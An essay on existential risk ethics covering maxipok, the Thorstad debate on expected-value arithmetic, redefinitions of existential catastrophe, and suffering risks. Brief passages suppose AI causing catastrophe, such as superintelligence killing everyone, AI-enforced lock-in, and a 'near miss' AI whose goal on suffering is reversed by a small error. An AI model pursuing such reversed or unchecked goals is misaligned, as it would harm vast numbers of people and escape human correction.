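Bostrom offered a rule, which he called maxipok, for people acting from an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole: "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. No action can entirely rule out extinction, because a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could arrive at any moment. Bostrom concluded that under maximin everyone should start partying, because the rule requires whatever action would be best if extinction were imminent.

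Bostrom recommended maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities, because altruism is scarce and he wanted people to direct it where it would do the most good. He did not think the rule was always valid, since people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

Even for someone who cares only about expected value, maxipok is an approximation. If *p* is the probability of an OK outcome, the expected value of the future is *p* times the average value of OK outcomes, plus (1 − *p*) times the average value of catastrophes. Raising *p* is the best policy if nothing else people do makes much difference to those two averages. But suppose OK outcomes are worth 1 and catastrophes are worth 0. A project that raises *p* from 80% to 81% gives an expected value of 0.81, while one that leaves *p* at 80% and doubles the value of OK outcomes gives 1.6. Maxipok favours the first project,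 although the second is almost twice as good. Critics attacked the rule on these grounds in 2026.

Bostrom argued in his paper that because the future could be so long, a slightly more efficient use of resources might be worth a temporary loss of welfare now. That argument gives a reason to worry about maxipok, which would treat two OK outcomes as equally good even though they could differ by much more than a slight gain in efficiency.

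### The arithmetic behind the rule

The argument for maxipok depends mostly on the size of the future. If 10¹⁶ people live over the next billion years, which is Bostrom's conservative estimate, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point gains 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives.

He meant the estimate as a lower bound, but it describes a future in which nobody leaves the Earth and no minds run on computers. If people never acquired the technology for either, Bostrom would have to class their billion years as plateauing, and therefore as an existential catastrophe. A world that stopped at 10¹⁶ lives would miss out on nearly all of the 10⁵² lives in his larger estimate. The figure of 100 million lives is therefore the value of a tiny reduction in extinction risk if the best alternative to extinction were stagnation.

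The larger example contains a mistake. Bostrom gave the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being correct, and considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He put the expected value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰ lives, so the published figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers found the error in a forum thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

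The mistake understates Bostrom's case, so correcting it strengthens his conclusion. Because the argument holds even when the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten billion, it depends almost entirely on the estimate of 10⁵² lives and the assumption that present actions can affect whether those lives occur.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged that assumption in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He accepted the total view for the sake of argument and asked whether the calculations were right. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

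Thorstad starts by noting that the conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive ten million centuries, not just this one. If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the probability of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting the whole period, *r* must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many of the writers he criticises put the risk for this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad therefore argues that a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, though it sounds tiny, is enormous if it refers to the total risk over a billion years.

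People today have much more influence over the risk in their own century than in later ones. Preventing a disaster now still leaves humanity exposed to later disasters, which Thorstad calls background risk. If each century has a billion lives and a constant risk *r*, the expected number of future lives is a billion × (1 − *r*)/*r*. This is 4 billion at 20% risk per century and about 100 billion at 1%. Reducing only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ adds 10⁻⁸ × a billion/*r* expected lives, which is 50 at 20% risk and 1,000 at 1%, compared with Bostrom's figure of 100 million.

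The case for reducing existential risk therefore gets weaker as the risk gets higher, provided that the risk stays high. This is the opposite of what most people would expect. Pessimists can avoid this result by adopting what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

Thorstad applied the same reasoning to an estimate published by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last another million years with a population of ten billion. In their most favourable model, each year of life gained could cost as little as 12.5 cents. Thorstad found that this minimum rises to $50 if the total risk is 20% per century, and to $250 if the programme also reduces the risk only in this century. He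 put the cost of a year of life through the best global health programmes at about $100.

His last objection is that Bostrom's estimates assume there will be roughly as many people as the available resources can support, but birth rates have been falling in most of the world. Thorstad cited a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have an average of 1.66 children, and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are ever born after today. If 30 billion is right, a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the risk of extinction is worth at most 300 future lives.

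### Replies to Thorstad

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, replied to Thorstad in the comments on a forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He said that Thorstad had found debatable assumptions about the future, not mistakes in moral mathematics. He argued that the action in Bostrom's example only has to help humanity survive until a time when the risk might fall for other reasons, not keep the risk low for ten million centuries. Ord thought that even a one in a million chance of this would be enough for Bostrom's calculation, and that the real chance was much higher. He pointed out that nautiluses have been around for 500 million years.

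If the chance of long survival is one in a million, future lives far outweigh present ones only if the future could be very large. That chance reduces the conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives to an expected 10¹⁰. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save an expected 100 future lives, not many more than the 82 it would save among people already alive. If the chance of long survival is 1%, the same reduction would save about a million future lives.

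Ord was less impressed by the population forecasts. He thought the number of people the available resources can support was a rough guide to future population, but probably a better one than projecting current birth rates over millions of years. He agreed that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of reducing risk now, and said he had made the same point in *The Precipice*. He also praised Thorstad's discussion of how hard it would be to make every later generation keep the risk low.

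A forum essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions the assumption that extinction risk is constant. The Stern Review, an influential British government report on climate change, used a risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The essay argues that a constant rate treats every danger like nuclear war, which could happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist. Other dangers are concentrated in a period of transition. Superintelligent AI, for example, might kill everyone when it first appears, but much of the danger might be over if humanity survives that period. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

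Bostrom suggested that colonies on many planets, a shortage of new dangerous technologies and better foresight might make the risk of subsequent ruination low. Such changes could also end a time of perils. He did not estimate how likely humanity was to reach a stage where these conditions held.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that Thorstad's corrections would reduce the value of preventing extinction by only a few factors of ten. A 0.01% chance that the estimate of 10⁵² lives is correct still gives an expected 10⁴⁸ future lives. Dividing this by 100 to allow for later disasters, and by another 100 in case people choose to have few descendants, leaves 10⁴⁴.

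Thorstad answered this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He objected that his critics were assigning probabilities such as 1% without offering evidence. Their argument needs a version of the time of perils hypothesis in which the risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad saw no reason to assume that this combination had a probability anywhere near 1%. For comparison, he said he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He also warned that each such reply uses up some of the original advantage, so a defender who gives up a few factors of ten over the time of perils, and more over population and moral theory, may eventually have no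 advantage left.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted, replied under the forum copy of the post that his point had been about how expected value works. He thought Thorstad had treated the lack of conclusive evidence for the time of perils as a reason to disregard it, when even a 1% chance would make the expected stakes high. He also thought the hypothesis was far more credible than eternal carols.

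The disagreement is therefore mostly about one probability, and the threshold for it depends on which of Bostrom's numbers is used. In the conservative case, future lives count for more than present ones only if the chance of surviving the full billion years is greater than about one in a million. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the threshold is roughly 10⁻⁴². Hardly anyone could claim to know that a coherent story about the future was less likely than that. But if such improbable outcomes can decide the calculation, that may be a reason to doubt expected value as a guide to action. Ord suggested that this would have been a better criticism than the ones Thorstad chose.

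## Later redefinitions of existential catastrophe

Several years before Ord's exchange with Thorstad, he and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making expected value part of the definition of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They wanted to solve a problem with Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss of potential. When a disaster happens, it may be impossible to tell whether people will ever recover from it.

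### A tyranny that might end

Cotton-Barratt and Ord began by showing why it is too narrow to count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a totalitarian regime uses mass surveillance to control the whole Earth for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But the regime had already done most of the damage, and once nobody could remove it, humanity was bound to die out eventually. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the regime's takeover, which seems right.

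Bostrom's definition does not make clear whether the takeover is still an existential catastrophe if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If it isn't, the term leaves out an event that people should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons as an existential catastrophe. If it is, and humanity later escapes, people will have recovered from a loss that was supposed to be permanent.

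Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed a different test: an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out a large share of the future's expected value. By "value" they meant whatever people care about and want in the world. Suppose the expected value of the future is 80 units before the takeover. Life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of overthrowing it, which would restore humanity's earlier prospects. The expected value then changes as follows:

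| Event | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes power | 80 | 0.8 | 99% lost |
| The last chance of escape disappears | 0.8 | 0 | 100% lost |
| Humanity escapes instead | 0.8 | 80 | A hundredfold gain |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity eventually escapes, because it is judged by how it changed humanity's prospects at the time. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event such as the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The chance of such an event is an "existential hope". They thought the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because it may have made the planet's future far more valuable.

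Defining catastrophes by the share of remaining value they destroy can be misleading. In the example, losing the last chance destroys all the value that remained, but that is only 0.8 units, whereas the takeover destroyed 79.2. Preventing the takeover would have been worth 99 times as much, yet both events have the same name. Losses can also build up without any single event being large enough to count. Ten setbacks that each destroyed a fifth of the remaining value would together leave only 11% of the original value.

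The definition gives stranger results if the future could be worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 55% chance of a future worth +100 and a 45% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is +10. An event that lowers the chance of the good future to 50% reduces the expected value to zero, the same as extinction. Under the definition, this shift of five percentage points would be as great a catastrophe as the death of everyone. Someone who accepts the numbers may have to accept that conclusion, but most people mean something very different by "catastrophe".

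Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people preparing the world for whatever obstacles may come are pursuing existential hope, while people trying to avert specific threats are reducing existential risk. Greaves doubts that the two aims are so distinct, since the obstacles may themselves be threats. If humanity has a 50% chance of some great achievement, and its future is worth 100 with the achievement and 10 without it, the expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would remove 45, so anything that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two aims become distinct when success is almost certain. At 99%, the expected value is 99.1, so success would add less than 1 while failure would remove about 89.

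### Ord's account of destroyed potential

In his own book, *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) went back to the language of potential, defining existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorted the catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

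Ord's classes do not depend on technological maturity. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a permanent dictatorship counts as stagnation if it never reaches maturity and may count as a flawed realisation if it does. Ord treats it as a dystopia either way, so classifying it does not require judging how close its technology is to the limits of what is possible.

In *The Precipice*, Ord explained humanity's potential as all the futures still open to it, including those that need tools nobody has invented yet. He thought people's choices could close off futures but could not create new possibilities, so any loss of potential is permanent. His definition of existential catastrophe also included cases where minor forms of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remain, such as a tyranny with a 1% chance of ending, although he left the exact threshold vague. Convergence Analysis suggests explicitly covering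 such cases by defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

Ord used "collapse" for a worldwide return to life before agriculture, without cities, writing or laws. The Black Death killed between 20% and 50% of Europeans without causing a collapse, so he thought a disaster would probably have to kill more than half the population in every region to cause one. Even then, he expected survivors to rebuild, because civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times and they would have crops, livestock and materials from the ruins. Reworking old railway tracks, for example, is easier than smelting iron from ore. Collapse would be unrecoverable if the disaster had also damaged the environment too badly for rebuilding. If the largest surviving group was too small to sustain itself, humanity would go extinct. Estimates of the minimum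 viable population range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

People might choose a dystopia without a dictator imposing it. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples, such as a world that never recognises some serious injustice, or one that replaces humans with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Permanently giving up further technological progress would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has already achieved. Ord compared this to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at first, but the child may lose most of the life they could have had.

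That condition makes Ord's position more cautious than Bostrom's, because Bostrom classed a permanent end to progress short of maturity as stagnation whatever the resulting world was like. But it also means that people must decide how much better things could have been before they can apply Ord's definition to such a world.

Ord also distinguished destroying potential from wasting it. People might spend the whole future harming one another, or never do anything worthwhile. He thought such a future could be terrible without being an existential catastrophe, because no decisive event had caused it. A civilisation that could reform at any moment but never does would keep its potential for as long as it lasted without fulfilling it. Anyone who cares about how the future actually goes would want to prevent that as well.

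### Three readings of "potential"

Ord deliberately did not say exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves examines three ways to make the idea precise and rejects two.

One reading equates potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this with a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global regime will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, only much less likely, so on this reading the takeover destroys no potential. Even extinction might not destroy any, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity atom for atom.

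Another approach equates potential with the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. But dictators are part of humanity, and the best course would presumably be for them to give up power. Assuming that everyone acts well therefore removes the danger that makes a permanent dictatorship frightening.

The remaining possibility is that "potential" means the expected value of the future, given how people are likely to behave. Greaves considers this the best reading. On this reading, Ord's definition is equivalent in theory to the one he and Cotton-Barratt proposed five years earlier.

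The choice between defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential and as a loss of expected value matters most to pessimists. Someone who thinks humanity could do wonderful things but probably won't may believe that extinction would destroy a great deal of potential but very little expected value. Ord argued that even a person who expects the future to do more harm than good should want to protect humanity for now, because later generations will know more about whether its survival is worthwhile.

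An expected value calculation can account for this argument. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −200, so its expected value is −50. If people could find out which future they faced and peacefully bring humanity to an end in the bad case, the expected value would be +50 (half of 100 plus half of zero). The result depends on people learning the truth in time and acting on it. A pessimist who doubts they would has no reason to change the original estimate, even if the future is called "potential".

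### Greaves's other test cases

Greaves also asks whether a catastrophe should be defined by the value it actually destroys or by the value it could be expected to destroy. Suppose someone helps a stranger cross the road, and this unpredictably leads to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. By the first definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but harmless, because nobody could have known, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to disaster.

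It may seem natural to avoid this result by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were part of that disaster. But this would exclude the clearest existential catastrophes, since most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed. Greaves therefore prefers expected losses, and compares the loss from an event with the loss from immediate, painless extinction. If *V* is the expected value beforehand, *V*ₑ the expected value given the event, and *V*ₓ the expected value given extinction, the event is an existential catastrophe when

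*V* − *V*ₑ > α(*V* − *V*ₓ),

where α is a large fraction. With *V* at 80 and *V*ₓ at zero, an α of 90% means that the expected value must fall below 8. Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable. A regime with a 20% chance of being overthrown, leaving an expected value of 16, would be an existential catastrophe under the lower threshold but not the higher one. She regards this vagueness as appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

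By comparing the loss with extinction, Greaves's formula corrects an oversight in the 2015 definition, which referred simply to "expected value". Suppose distant aliens, whom nothing on Earth can affect, have lives worth 1,000 units in total, and humanity's future is worth 80. Human extinction would then remove only about 7% of the universe's value, so it would not be an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition. Greaves's formula leaves out the aliens' value because it is the same whether or not humanity survives.

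In another case, *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship controls the world and has advanced AI that makes it impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to defeat it and puts the chance of a lock-in at 20%. Suppose the future is worth 100 if they can win and nothing if they cannot. If they later learn the truth, the expected value of the future falls from 80 to almost zero. Yet the discovery seems only to reveal an existential catastrophe that had already happened, rather than to be one itself.

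Greaves's solution, which comes from decision theory, is to ask what the discovery would cause rather than what people should believe after learning of it. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not create one, so the probability stays at 20% and the expected value at 80. This way of adjusting probabilities, which philosophers call "counterfactual imaging", has to include some imaginary worlds in which the evidence is misleading.

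Greaves means the probabilities that the available evidence supports, which creates a puzzle about the past. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, the takeover is part of the evidence in 2023 and no longer changes the expected value of anything. She suggests judging the event by the evidence available before it happened.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had instead used objective probabilities, under which the chance of recovery can be close to zero even if nobody knows it. This avoids the puzzle but leaves open which objective probabilities to use. If the laws of physics determine everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 100%, and no event could change the future's expected value. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even"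 makes sense only as a probability at the level of politics. Greaves thinks a definition could use probabilities of that kind, but leans towards her own approach because she finds it less complicated.

In her last case, a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century who live in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, and by 2200 life has returned to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that the definition might exclude it by requiring a permanent loss, to focus attention on the dangers people actually worry about. Her preferred definition includes this requirement.

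Bostrom's use of the word "permanent" caused trouble in the case of a tyranny that might end. Greaves seems to avoid the problem by using the word to describe how the expected loss is spread over time. When a tyranny takes over, the expected quality of life falls for every later century, even if there is a small chance that the regime will fall. But her definition excludes some events that are as bad as extinction by her own measure. Someone who gives special weight to suffering could reasonably object that a disaster should not need to last forever to belong in the same category.

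### Whose values?

What counts as "value" or "potential" depends on a judgement about what is worth having. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unusual group has been making that judgement for everyone else. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to Bostrom's early papers. It combines total utilitarianism; transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living has value; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever is expected to be best for the very distant future.

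In their most effective example, Cremer and Kemp compare a future in which a nuclear war soon kills everyone with one in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme classes both as existential catastrophes, but they suspect that few people would consider the two morally equivalent.

Elsewhere they overstate Bostrom's position, writing that he considers anything short of fully exploiting the available matter a failure. A civilisation can be technologically mature in his sense without using most of its powers, and its future is a flawed realisation only if it can never achieve more than a small part of the possible value.

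Cremer and Kemp use surveys to support the charge that these views are unrepresentative. In one, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. These figures show that few people adopt the labels or join the organisations, but they are weaker evidence of how many would accept the conclusions. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the wider population would agree with transhumanist ideas, and that being unusual does not make a view wrong. They object to relying on one such view when its supporters advise governments about risks to everybody.

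Cremer and Kemp do not think Ord's more neutral wording solves the problem. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first, and then spend a long time deciding together what to do with its potential, a process he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might rule out many plausibly good futures, but they expect much more disagreement about other cases. For example, a transhumanist might see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else might see it as a way to stay safe.

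Ord, like Bostrom, can reply that people should keep their options open, but deciding which options are worth keeping already requires some view of what is good. A treaty that made world dictatorship permanently impossible would close off many possible futures, yet hardly anyone would call it a loss of potential. Some decisions also cannot wait. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Bostrom's argument that preventing catastrophe might require extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian government could take over. People who disagree about freedom will disagree about whether such measures would protect or endanger humanity's potential.

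### Reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism

Bostrom and Ord both deny that their concern about existential risk depends on utilitarianism. Bostrom appealed to loyalty to a shared human project and a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. Wiblin (2017) reports in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* that Ord already believed the welfare of future generations should come first, whether a person's morality rests on common sense, rules, virtue, cooperation or keeping options open.

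In *The Precipice*, Ord gave several such reasons. The most obvious is that a catastrophe in the coming century could kill billions of people alive today. He also quoted the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. When Ord's daughter was born, he told his parents that he could never repay them for what they had done for him, and they replied that people pass such a debt on to their children. If humanity ended, it would abandon projects that earlier generations had entrusted to it and lose its last chance to make amends for past wrongs. Ignoring the danger would also show that humanity as a whole lacks prudence and patience. And if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong.

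Cremer and Kemp reply that reasons like these explain why many moral theories should oppose extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

This reply is largely right, because Ord's reasons do not support all his conclusions equally. A debt to earlier generations is a strong reason to prevent extinction or collapse, and perhaps a regime that ended scientific inquiry, but a weak reason to worry about a comfortable world that stopped inventing things while preserving all the culture it had inherited. Concern for people alive today gives no reason to object if everyone freely decided not to have children, which Ord recognised as a painless way for humanity to die out. The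 case for treating either outcome as comparable to a nuclear war depends much more on the value of what the future could have contained.

Whether extinction would be bad is also disputed, because some philosophers think it does no wrong to people who are never born. Ord argues that all but the least plausible of these views still support protecting future generations from an unrecoverable collapse, because those generations would have to live with its effects. More people might therefore agree that a permanent tyranny or a ruined world would be bad than that extinction would be. Extinction's advantage as a subject of study is that people with different values can agree on whether it has happened.

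### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. "Extinction ethics" would ask whether human extinction is good or bad, and why. "Existential ethics" would ask what kinds of society are desirable, now and in the distant future. The other two would use scientific risk analysis to study the causes and probability of global catastrophes and of human extinction. As a first step in existential ethics, researchers could describe dystopias that most moral theories would reject, without having to agree on an ideal future.

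Part of the appeal of redefining existential catastrophe is precision. Cremer and Kemp complain that none of the existing definitions specifies how much potential or expected value must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last. Two researchers could disagree about whether the same regime was an existential catastrophe only because one used a threshold of 50% and the other 90%.

Values would still affect the study of extinction, starting with who counts as human. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to focus on the existing species, *Homo sapiens*, because scientists can study it and its members can say what future they want. But Greaves, like Bostrom, denies that the biological species is what matters. If humans gradually evolved into another species, that would count as extinction under a strictly biological definition, while applying a broader one would require a judgement about what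 made humans valuable.

Greaves considers more generally whether a definition of existential catastrophe should avoid value judgements, an idea that Cotton-Barratt and Ord each suggested to her in correspondence. She is not convinced that avoiding them would make disagreements easier to handle. People with different values could agree on which events met a purely descriptive definition, but they would disagree about how bad those events were. If the definition were evaluative, they would agree that existential catastrophes were terrible but disagree about which events qualified.

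For scientific work, she suggests keeping the evaluative concept to choose which events to study, then studying them in more neutral terms. Like Cremer and Kemp's proposal, this would let researchers estimate how likely a world dictatorship is and how long it might last without first agreeing on how much of humanity's potential it would destroy. Someone would still have to decide which dangers to study, and Cremer and Kemp want the public to have a say in that decision.

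## S-risks, or suffering on an astronomical scale

Greaves's case of the sadist, whose victims all suffer within one century, falls outside her preferred definition of existential catastrophe. It fits easily into another category, the *s-risk* (suffering risk), which is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth to date.

The term grew out of an essay by Brian Tomasik, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015), which argues that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. Tomasik did not want to oppose colonisation outright, since many people care about humanity's spread into the cosmos. He recommended trying to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, instead of trying to ensure that it happens.

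David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, argued for making s-risks a priority in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). (They cite a version of Tomasik's essay from 2013, and a later version of the essay carries the date 2023, so references to it vary.)

Max Daniel introduced the idea to newcomers in *S-risks* (2017), a talk at a Boston conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money. He began with an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which a man called Matt has to make Greta, a human mind copied onto a small device, work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel then asked his audience to imagine a vast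 population of such minds suffering the same treatment, because a single victim is not enough to make an s-risk.

### Suffering compared with the past or the future

Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In the current text of their essay, last edited in 2019, "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average across all possible futures. They count only suffering that people could influence, so misery in a part of the universe that nobody from Earth can reach doesn't affect the threshold.

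Daniel instead defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The published version of his talk opens with the other definition and gives his own further down, so readers can easily miss the difference.

If all past suffering on Earth is one unit, and the future is expected to contain 10,000 units that people could influence, an event that would add 100 units easily meets Daniel's standard. But it would raise expected future suffering by only 1%, so Althaus and Gloor might not count it. If humanity is instead expected to stay on Earth and cause only another tenth of a unit, an event that added a further tenth would double expected future suffering but fall far short of Daniel's standard.

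Measuring against expected future suffering is more useful for setting priorities, because it picks out the events that account for much of the suffering anyone could prevent. But the threshold is higher for people who expect more suffering. Someone who already expects a galaxy full of factory farms would not count one more planet of them as an s-risk, although an optimist would.

If s-risks are defined by comparison with past suffering, a large future might qualify even if it were mostly good. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this point in its problem profile *‘S-risks’* (2022). It considers at least some future suffering very likely, and thinks there could be vastly more than there has been so far, especially if many more individuals are living varied lives. It adds that people who talk about s-risks often mean something narrower: outcomes worse than human extinction. An estimate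 of how likely s-risks are is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which definition it uses.

### Where s-risks and existential risks overlap

Althaus and Gloor wanted a new term because they thought Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk "lumps together" events that cause vast suffering and events that cause extinction or prevent humanity from reaching its potential. They pointed out that extinction is not the worst possible outcome under many value systems. They also complained that people often used "existential risk" to mean only extinction, which left out the quality of the future. One of their examples was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose mission statement in 2016 referred to "human extinction-level risks".

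Bostrom acknowledged such futures in 2013, when he labelled the far end of his severity scale "hellish". But his maxipok rule treats all existential catastrophes alike. If humanity were certain to die out painlessly, an action that instead condemned it to eternal torment would leave the probability of an OK outcome at zero. Maxipok would therefore give no reason to reject that action, though most people would want a rule that did.

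In his talk, Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and as the worst of them, because he defined them as having the largest scope and severity. *Risks of astronomical suffering*, an entry on the LessWrong community wiki, still classifies them this way and calls them a useful reminder that some existential risks are frightening because they cause bad experiences, not just because they prevent good ones.

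An example from Althaus and Gloor shows that the subclass claim is not always true. In a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The number of victims is astronomical, so the event is an s-risk. But there is only one victim for every ten billion happy individuals, which would be less than one person in today's world. Humanity's potential is almost entirely intact, so the event isn't an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that the future would have been slightly better if the 10²⁵ had been happy too, but that is lost potential only in a very weak sense.

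The two categories therefore overlap without either containing the other:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | A permanent dictatorship that fills the galaxy with tormented minds | The painless extinction of humanity |
| **Not an existential risk** | 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future of 10³⁵ happy ones | A world war from which humanity recovers |

In June 2019 Daniel added a qualification to the published talk. He asked readers to imagine a universe with one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Anyone who believes that this universe could fulfil humanity's potential must accept that some s-risks are not existential risks. That belief requires thinking that the happiness, or something else of value, outweighs the suffering.

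Both examples depend on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. If they count equally, Daniel's universe is good overall, but if suffering counts more than three times as much, it is worse than an empty one. In the example with 10³⁵ happy individuals, suffering would have to count ten billion times as much to cancel the happiness. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If the 10²⁵ unhappy beings suffered that badly, these people would say the event had ruined the future and would have grounds for calling it an existential catastrophe, so for them the lower left box of the table is empty.

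### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by what would cause the suffering. Tobias Baumann, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, warned that his examples are informed guesses and that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. He compared predicting s-risks to a medieval scholar trying to foresee the atomic bomb.

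An *incidental* s-risk arises when someone's efficient way of achieving a goal causes a great deal of suffering as a side effect, which they don't care about or aren't willing to make sacrifices to prevent. Baumann compares this to factory farming, in which the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat is to keep animals in miserable conditions. He doesn't count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because he requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. But future economies might depend on artificial minds in the same way, and those minds might be able to suffer. An advanced AI system might also run huge numbers of simulations to predict how people would behave, and the simulated people might be conscious. Daniel worried particularly about a "voiceless" first generation of artificial minds, which could not use written language and so could not tell anyone that they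 were in pain.

In an *agential* s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose. The motive could be sadism, hatred of another group, a desire to punish, or strategy, as when one side in a war carries out a terrible threat because the other didn't give in. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni adds the "near miss". Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would have no particular reason to increase it. If designers almost succeeded in teaching an AI to care about suffering, it would be more dangerous, because a small error could reverse its aim. OpenAI encountered a harmless version of this in 2019, when a bug led a language model to produce the kind of text that people had rated worst.

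A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be true on many other planets. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk instead. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others, partly because nobody has observed alien life. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not rule out sentient ones. Baumann admits that "risk" is an odd word for suffering that may already be happening, but he uses it to mean the risk that people will fail to reduce such suffering when they could.

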